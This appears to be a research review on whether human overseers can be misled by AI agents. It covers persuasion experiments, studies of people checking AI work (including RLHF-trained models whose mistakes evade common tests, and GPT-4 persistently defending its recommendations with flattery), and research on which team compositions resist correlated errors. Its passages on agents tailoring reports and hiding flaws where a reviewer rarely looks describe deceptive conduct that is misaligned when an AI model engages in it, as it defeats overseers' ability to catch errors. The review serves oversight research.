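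The AI models won largely because they wrote so much. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers suggest that more claims may make a person more likely to encounter arguments that suit her. If so, an AI can partly make up for not tailoring its arguments by making more of them.

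Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the unrestricted AI made more than two claims a minute, too many for anyone to check in that time. An overseer who can check a report against the logs is in a better position, but less so if the report is long and the deadline is close.

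In a separate experiment, the AI also influenced how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers.

Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. This fading would do little to protect oversight, because a reviewer may sign an approval on the day she reads the report.

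### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue, which people seldom do with a chatbot in everyday life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. The chatbot then began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

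After eight weeks, these people's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the first shift was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the second to 21.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. To estimate the effect on people it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of participants who had at least one persuasive conversation, which was 51 percentage points:

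**0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations**

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a lack of opportunities can't be the whole explanation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

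Participants noticed the covert attempt to some extent. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The voters' main protection was that the chatbot had to wait for an opening. An overseer lacks this protection because she asks the agent about the very thing she has to decide. In a smaller test from the same project, closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. However, participants were giving opinions and had no evidence of their own to inspect.

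An AI model can also influence people through their own writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes, as Requarth describes.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the participants didn't notice their attitudes had shifted, and that telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings had protected people from misinformation in earlier studies. People may find it harder to discount an argument once they have written it as their own. An overseer who drafts her assessment with an AI assistant could face the same difficulty, even if she has read a warning about the assistant.

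### Knowledge, enjoyment of thinking and repeated contact

These experiments provide little evidence about experts, but some of them recorded traits that experts tend to have. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. The lead may have been smaller in the second group because knowledge helped people resist the AI, or because the human persuaders did better with informed listeners. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites another experiment in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's knowledge of the topic and how involved they felt.

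Enjoying hard thinking may not protect people from being persuaded by AI. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 Italians who talked with an AI model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. Participants with a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) reported that the conversations had changed their opinions more. So did those who were more agreeable or extraverted, and especially those who trusted AI models.

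The people who enjoyed thinking may have been more willing to follow a good argument, or more honest about having changed their minds. Carrillo and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of change and had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI. Participants' conviction in their original position also stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. So the result is weak evidence that reflective people are easy to manipulate, but it gives an overseer no reason to assume that enjoying argument will protect her.

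Repeated contact can make people more resistant, at least when the AI is often wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with prizes for accuracy. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to persuade them of the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55 per cent with Claude and 62 per cent with a human.

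At first, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders' advice. The gap shrank by about one point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Liu and colleagues think people complied less as they discovered that Claude was unreliable. An overseer would have no such chance to learn from an agent that did honest work for months and misled her only once.

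### What months of work could reveal

Over months of shared work, an agent could learn things about an overseer that are more useful for tailoring than her age and party affiliation. It could see which arguments she has accepted, what she takes pride in and which kinds of evidence she rarely opens. In the simple model above, this would raise *q*, the chance of picking the better argument. Knowing which evidence she rarely opens might also show the agent where a flaw would go unnoticed. A voter's profile has no equivalent information, because voters aren't expected to check a model's work.

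Tailoring can also include giving a person feedback about herself, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes from fitting the content to her. The political experiments mainly tested the fit of the content. An agent that tells a reviewer how thorough her past reviews were is giving feedback, which appeals more directly to her professional self-image. None of these experiments tested such an appeal on people whose job was to judge the persuader's work.

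Evidence also suggests that a richer profile wouldn't add much more. In the British experiments, some models had the participant's own explanation of her view, which reveals more about her beliefs than her age does, and the gain was still below one point. Tailoring may help even less with technical decisions if the same test result convinces every competent reviewer.

However, an average can hide large differences between people. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved one person in twenty by 8.6 points and had no effect on the rest. An election campaign might value the two about equally, but a team whose release decision rests on one reviewer would care a great deal whether she was among the few who were strongly affected.

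## Studies of people checking AI work

People in the studies closest to an overseer's job had some way to test what an AI model told them, unlike the voters in the persuasion experiments. They questioned the model, searched the web or ran the code, but still accepted many wrong answers. None of these studies tailored messages to individuals, though in one, training led the model to make mistakes that were hard to catch with the checks people used.

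### Questioning the model

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick logged every exchange and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the study covered 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person.

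When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation or pointed out a problem, it first added supporting statistics and analysis. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. After more challenges it used a wider mix of tactics, such as vouching for its own credibility and writing "we" as if it and the consultant were partners.

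The assistants tested by Yao and colleagues, which could answer only with a single letter, often gave in instead. In a long analysis, a model can admit a small mistake and tell the consultant she was right to raise it without changing its conclusion. An overseer who gets such a reply may wrongly believe that her check worked.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, so they were probably a subset of the 244 who took part. If so, about 70 per cent of the consultants never challenged the model, which could matter more than anything GPT-4 wrote to the others.

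Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor. A consultant who asks for justification should expect more analysis, and a model with a sound recommendation should keep it. Without a correct answer to compare with, nobody can tell when GPT-4's persistence was reasonable.

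The published summaries also don't show how much each tactic changed the consultants' decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes only what the flood of data "could" do to their judgement. The study is therefore good evidence that questioning a model can produce more persuasion, but weak evidence that the persuasion works on professionals.

### Searching for mistakes elsewhere

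Checking outside the chat avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that people find the mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Participants went through three steps for each question:

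1. They estimated how likely each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final estimates.

Half of them also received a list of six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants without the list were right 74 per cent of the time and those with it 73 per cent. They would have done just as well by accepting every answer. The research had some value, because participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong, but their confidence in its wrong answers still rose.

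Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and had taken this as support for its answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

A search that finds nothing is evidence for an answer only if it would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose that an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and that a search turns up no objection to a right answer 95 per cent of the time. How much a clean search should reassure the searcher then depends on how often she misses real mistakes (all figures are invented):

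| Who searches | Chance of missing a real mistake | Chance that the answer is right after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| A layperson | 90% | 76% |
| An expert | 20% | 93% |
| An expert, when the mistake lies where she rarely looks | 70% | 80% |

The layperson should hardly change her mind, while the expert has good reason to feel surer. But if an agent has learned where the expert rarely looks, she will still feel 93 per cent sure when she should be 80 per cent sure. Her confidence is based on her record of catching ordinary mistakes, which nobody had hidden where she would miss them.

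Recchia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to expert judges. They adjusted for participants' experience in medicine, law and invented languages, and none of these made a significant difference. This is a weak test of expertise because their statistical model treated legal experience as having the same effect on a question about surgery as on one about contracts.

### Arguments for both answers

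An earlier version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in full. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions from the same subjects with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read arguments an AI model had written for both possible answers. The model's own guess was right on three of each person's four questions.

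People were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75 per cent of the time.

When the model's guess was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments may have made people more sceptical in general, rather than better at spotting mistakes. On average, the odds people gave to the model's guess rose about threefold if they had read both arguments and about fivefold if they hadn't. The researchers found no sign that this gap depended on whether the guess was right.

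Questioning the model sometimes helped people find the right answer. In 72 conversations, people answered correctly although the model's original guess was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation.

### An earlier success that may not last

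In a more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people sent fewer messages in the conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

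Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose that a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and that the model gets 70 per cent of any set of questions right. Together they score:

**30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79**

This beats the model's 70, even though no one has checked the model's answers. But a newer model that can also give those 30 answers scores 79 alone, so the person adds nothing. If this is how the people in 2022 succeeded, similar results will disappear as models learn what their overseers know.

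The transcripts can't prove this explanation, since people may simply have sent fewer messages on easy questions. On a second task, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference. That fits the explanation, because people had no knowledge of their own to contribute.

### Mistakes that fit the way people check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known evidence that training can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. Researchers gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Everyone judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

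| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. A pilot study had found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. After this training, some wrong programs passed every test that a student wrote. The code was also harder to read, which made the students rely more on their tests. The model had no information about any individual student, but its mistakes ended up in places that students as a group didn't check.

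Trained experts can be predictable too. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), specialists had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves and comparing the marks. An overseer who grades before seeing the AI's mark forms her own judgment, but she can't do this with ten thousand lines of logs. Some groups proposed checking only tests with full marks, no marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst. That saves time but leaves ordinary-looking tests unchecked.

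Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF produces models like those in the 2024 study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the software had cut the texts so short that the model could not have determined the answer to about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model did not receive the texts, so it could reward only how good an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct.

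Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general user preferences with complete texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had hardly changed in the original study. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

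The criticism does not change the finding that the 45 evaluators accepted more wrong answers. It suggests that a model learns to sound convincing when its training gives it no way to answer correctly. Developers would normally avoid this problem on simple questions, but it could still occur on hard ones, where neither the model nor its raters can tell which answer is correct.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. On a set of marketplace questions, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results do not measure whether people came to believe anything false.

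### Experts and lay people on the same task

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with other people in a field experiment. The 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a competition for global health ideas, either without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and reasons. The table shows the share of entries that screeners passed, calculated from the estimated effects.

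| GPT-4's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners with GPT-4 chose better entries than those without it, but that adding GPT-4's reasons brought no further improvement. The reasons increased GPT-4's influence only on matters of judgement, where a screener could not look up the answer.

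Experts and volunteers mostly reacted alike, unlike the clinicians whose experience helped them resist wrong advice. The exception was that when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry and gave reasons, mainly the volunteers followed its advice. This case most resembles a misleading safety report, which also gives a reviewer reasons to let something through, so the exception is mildly encouraging. But it is one significant result among six comparisons and could be a fluke.

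The experts may not have known much more about health than the volunteers, because Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for the organisation that ran the competition, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The entries also had no objectively right verdict, so following GPT-4 wasn't necessarily a mistake. The study gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with a review process protects people from a persuasive explanation, but it provides little evidence about specialists who can check the content.

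### How far safety researchers agree

If competent reviewers usually reach the same verdict, a colleague can notice when someone has misled one of them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

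The researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, and 49 per cent after the discussions, when chance would give 50. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs selected for strong confidence and a large gap in scores. On these, estimated agreement was 77 per cent, or 83 per cent by a stricter method that covers only 50 of the pairs.

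Suppose manipulation reversed a reviewer's preference between two proposals. If independent reviewers normally agree 53 per cent of the time, a colleague would disagree with her 53 per cent of the time instead of 47, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than 500 reversed verdicts. If they normally agree 77 per cent of the time, disagreement would rise from 23 to 77 per cent, and a handful of verdicts would be enough. In the formula for expected harm, weak agreement raises the chance that nobody catches the mistake, no matter how hard the reviewer is to mislead.

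A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal. More time would probably have helped, since 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. But Baig and colleagues attribute 23 per cent to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Careful reading would not settle those disagreements, and an agent could most easily tailor a proposal on these points because it could do so without making a false statement that a colleague could spot.

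Individual researchers may not be consistent over time either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) collected 7,938 ratings of research ideas from 63 scientists in two waves and challenged the assumption that scientists' judgements stay fixed. So if an overseer changes her mind after working with an agent, that alone is poor evidence that the agent influenced her.

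Nobody tried to influence the researchers in TASTE, and their disagreement doesn't prove that they would have been easy to sway, since people with firm views also disagree. People probably agree less about which research proposal is better than about whether a log shows a failed test, so an overseer's room for error will vary a great deal between tasks.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet combined real experts, answers known to be right or wrong, and messages fitted to the reader. The BCG task had no agreed answer, the freelancers were mostly working outside their own field, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* did not compare evaluators of different ability. An experiment that filled the gap could work as follows:

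1. Recruit specialists from two fields, such as software security and statistics, and have all of them review AI-written reports from both. Each person is then an expert on half of the reports and a layperson on the other half, so differences in intelligence, age or seniority can't explain the result.
2. Prepare reports whose conclusions are known to be right or wrong. Some wrong reports contain a false statement that the evidence contradicts, and others mislead only through what they leave out.
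3. Write each report in two versions of equal length, one general and one fitted to the reader's known views or professional self-image. Assign the versions at random. Participants agree beforehand to receive misleading reports, and no real decision depends on their verdicts.
4. Record each person's confidence before and after reading, which evidence she opens and whether she approves.

The main result would be the additional wrong approvals that tailoring causes:

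**effect of tailoring = wrong approvals of tailored reports − wrong approvals of general reports**

If this effect is larger in people's own field, expertise makes them more vulnerable to tailoring. Experts could still make fewer mistakes overall than laypeople, for example if tailoring raised wrong approvals from 20 to 35 per cent among experts and left the rate among laypeople at 40 per cent.

With those figures, about 50 specialists would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, if each judged 24 wrong reports and the judgements were independent. Adding 24 correct reports, to distinguish good judgement from general suspicion, would bring each specialist's total to 48, the same number of items each freelancer worked through for Recchia and colleagues. If tailoring raised experts' wrong approvals by only 5 percentage points instead of 15, the experiment would need more than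 400 specialists. That many may be hard to recruit in AI safety, where TASTE relied on ten.

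## Studies of groups: which team compositions resist

A second or third reviewer can catch a mistake that a manipulated colleague let through, but only if the same message hasn't misled that reviewer too. When reviewers make the same mistake because they share a weakness, their errors are correlated.

Suppose that three reviewers read a misleading report, and that each yields 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three yield in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³), and at least two of them in 10.4 per cent. Now suppose that a weakness they share makes all three yield together 10 per cent of the time. Each still yields 20 per cent of the time overall, so in the remaining cases each must yield with a lower probability, *q*:

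**q = (0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.111**

**chance that all three yield = 0.1 + 0.9 × q³ = 0.101**

| | Independent mistakes | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All three yield | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| At least two yield | 10.4% | 13.1% |

The shared weakness makes a wrong approval nearly thirteen times as likely if one objection is enough to block approval, but only about a quarter more likely if a majority decides. Independence therefore matters most to a team with a veto, because it relies on at least one member being unaffected.

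Adding reviewers with the same weakness hardly helps. Even with ten of them, all would still yield 10 per cent of the time. In a group of three, the chance that all yield would fall from 10.1 to 5.4 per cent if the shared weakness were halved to 5 per cent.

A veto also blocks more good work. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to one sound report in ten, independently of the others, a team in which any member can veto blocks about 27 per cent of sound reports, compared with about 3 per cent for a team that decides by majority. The higher rate may be acceptable for a major release but not for everyday approvals.

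### Crews that missed what one person missed

Research on automation suggests that colleagues' mistakes can be far from independent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automated system failed to flag, and to follow its wrong directions when other information contradicted them.

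If two people each missed a fifth of the problems independently, they would both miss only 4 per cent of them. The crews had no such advantage. Both members may have overlooked the same problems, or each may have left the checking to the other. Either way, this suggests that a second signature on an AI agent's report can add very little.

Groups may still handle AI advice better than individuals in some respects. Chiang and Li's *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* compared groups with individuals who used an AI model to judge whether offenders would reoffend. Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants* reports research finding that groups are more confident than individuals when they overturn a wrong AI recommendation, but this doesn't mean that they overturn wrong recommendations more often.

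### Mixed markets and price bubbles

Stock markets are a good place to study shared mistakes, because a price can stay too high only if several traders accept it. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) set up 30 markets of six traders each in Southeast Asia and North America. In 16 of them, all the traders belonged to the dominant local ethnic group. The other 14 included at least one member of an ethnic minority. Traders were randomly assigned to the two kinds of market.

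The traders saw one another in a waiting room, then traded from separate cubicles without knowing who had made which offer. They had all the information needed to calculate the stocks' true values, and they kept the money they made. Prices matched those values 58 per cent better in the mixed markets.

Before trading began, each person had answered ten pricing questions alone. Prices in the mixed markets were more accurate than these answers, while prices in the other markets were no more accurate and often less. Even people who had priced well alone accepted offers above the true value more readily when everyone around them came from their own ethnic group. Levine and colleagues think people trusted the decisions of others like themselves too much, and so examined those decisions less.

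The researchers also measured how much the traders in each market shared the same errors. These shared errors were larger in the single-group markets, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). The experiment's evidence that mixed markets price better is therefore stronger than its evidence that they do so because their traders' errors are less correlated.

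Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, objects that there were no markets made up only of minority traders, so the mixed markets may have done better because minority members who train in finance are unusually able. Traders in the two kinds of market did equally well on the pricing questions, which is some evidence against this explanation. But ten hypothetical questions could miss a talent for trading, and running markets with only minority traders would have settled the matter.

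It is also unclear how mixing could help people who never spoke to one another. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* suggests that traders judged values differently and learned from one another's prices. *Hidden figures* suggests that knowing the group was ethnically mixed may have been enough to make people think harder. By analogy, if the first explanation is right, an oversight team would need members who really judge differently, but if the second is right, it might be enough for reviewers to stop assuming that their colleagues think as they do. Both conclusions are inferences, and ethnicity is a poor proxy for school of thought among AI researchers.

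### What mixed juries discussed

Recordings of mock juries show what members of a group say to each other, which price data can't. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006), 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan watched a 30-minute summary of the real trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Most of the jurors came from an actual jury pool. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White and two Black members.

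| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Facts of the case discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Inaccurate statements | 4.14 | 7.28 |
| Inaccurate statements that nobody corrected | 1.36 | 2.43 |

Black jurors' contributions don't explain most of this. White jurors in mixed juries each raised 5.3 new facts on average, compared with 4.3 in all-White juries, and made fewer errors. Before deliberations began, 34 per cent of them privately favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 51 per cent of the jurors in all-White juries. Knowing who else was on the jury seems to have changed how they followed the trial.

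Only one of the 29 juries reached a guilty verdict, so the experiment couldn't show that the mixed juries decided better, though more facts and fewer errors should help a jury. The subject of race may also have affected the results. White jurors may take more care over a Black defendant when Black jurors are present, and reviewers reading a log file have no similar reason to be careful.

A later pair of experiments partly filled the gap. The psychologist Amanda Bergold describes them on the website of SPSP, a society for social psychologists. In the first, she and Margaret Kovera showed 433 Black and White adults either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. Racially mixed juries analysed the evidence in a more advanced way, but they were no better at telling a strong case from a weak one, because juries of every kind already reached verdicts that fitted the evidence.

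In the second experiment, 329 students played a game with Monopoly money that made some of them feel richer and more powerful than others. Juries that combined both groups also reasoned at a higher level. So the benefit for discussion isn't limited to racially mixed juries, but neither experiment found that mixed juries reached better verdicts. A harder case might have left more room for improvement. If the results carry over to oversight, which is again an inference, a mixed team would write a more thorough review but might not reach a different decision.

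### Disagreement and scattered information

Mixed groups might also do better because their members disagree. Testing this requires a task with a right answer and a way to vary people's opinions separately from their ability. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a task in which each person's share of the information points to the wrong answer, but the group's combined information points to the right one.

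Groups of three students had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, but each member received a selection of facts that made C look worse than the others:

| | Candidate C | Each other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the group had between them | 7 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
| What one member received | 3 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

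The researchers asked everyone for a first choice in private, then formed groups that agreed or disagreed. Altogether 135 groups made a decision:

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Different candidates, one member right | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Full information for everyone | 100% (19 of 19) |

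Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and ended the discussion without mentioning any of the information.

Groups with one dissenter chose correctly 44 per cent of the time, about as often as groups whose three members all held different opinions (43 per cent). A dissenter who was right helped far more than one who was wrong, so an overseer who objects to everything is a poor substitute for one who can recognise a flaw.

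The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong is less certain than the other results. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus did not find it. There, 12 per cent of groups given conflicting information found the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of groups whose information pointed the same way. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that their test was sounder because they formed groups based on the opinions people actually held. But this made the assignment partly non-random, and the few people who preferred C from the start may have been better judges than the rest.

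Overseers who divide a long log among themselves could be in a similar position. Each might find one small oddity among a lot of reassuring material, while the oddities together would reveal a serious fault. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests that when a team agrees early, its members should share what they have read instead of ending the discussion.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

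The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that real disagreement works better than a devil's advocate, someone whom a team that agrees too readily might ask to argue against the majority whatever they really think. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives her account of one experiment, in which people decided how much compensation to award. Each participant learned that two others also favored a low figure. In some groups, another person argued for a high one.

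The researchers scripted all the arguments, so the dissenter made the same ones whether participants believed the dissent was sincere or assigned by the experimenter. After the discussion, participants listed their thoughts about the case. An assigned dissenter seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. If that also happens on oversight teams, which nobody has tested, a staged objection could leave reviewers more confident in a bad approval.

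Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate by counting and assessing the solutions that people produced. One advocate's real opinion was unknown, one was known to agree with the assigned position, and one was known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter led to better results than all three. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the argument. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

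Devil's advocates may still be better than no dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which conclude that such techniques improve group decisions. This is compatible with Nemeth's findings, because the reviews examine whether artificial dissent helps, while Nemeth examines whether real dissent helps more. A reviewer who has found a problem therefore deserves more attention than one who is taking a turn as critic, and a team can't get real dissent by assigning someone to criticize unless its members already think differently.

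Most of these experiments studied students or members of the public for an hour or two. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three to see whether dissent would counter the habit of looking for information that supports the group's favourite option. The 2006 paper cites that study as evidence that a minority makes the majority more open to information that contradicts its view.

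### Political opponents who wrote better articles

Wikipedia provides evidence from people with strong convictions who worked together for much longer and outside an experiment. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied over 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much that editor had written in articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism, and used an algorithm to rate the quality of the articles.

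Articles were rated higher when their editors included a balance of committed liberals and conservatives. The researchers measured the spread of political views among an article's editors by its variance, which is zero if they all have the same politics and one if half are at each extreme. The odds of a higher quality rating were 18.6 times as high at a variance of one as at zero for political articles, 2.1 times as high for social issues and 1.9 times as high for science.

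The first figure sounds enormous, but a rise of one would take a team from complete agreement to a perfect split. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the relationship holds along the whole scale, a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by:

**18.6^0.04 ≈ 1.12**

That gain is modest for political articles, and the same calculation gives less than 3 per cent for science articles. A safety review is more like a science article than a political one, unless the reviewers' disagreements about AI are partly political.

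On the articles' discussion pages, politically mixed teams argued more but made fewer abusive comments. They discussed a narrower range of subjects in more varied language, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement of a neutral point of view. Balance seems to have mattered, since conflicts were more bitter and often ended in a ban when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group. One editor, recalling an intense dispute, admitted that "the article is in a better state" as a result. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats the political divisions among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

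Editors chose what to work on, so people who can stand to work with opponents may simply be better editors. The measure of their politics was also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party preferences of the 28 people the researchers could check. Applying any of this to AI oversight is inference, but Wikipedia's editors, like reviewers and unlike the traders and jurors, had to agree on a text that their opponents would inspect.

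### Why the average effect is so small

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), a meta-analysis of 615 reports, found that diversity in demographic traits, jobs and ways of thinking each had a positive correlation with performance, but all the correlations were below 0.1. Each kind of diversity therefore explains less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance between teams, so a mixed team won't always outperform a uniform one, although the experiments above might suggest otherwise. The link was somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which probably include most safety reviews.

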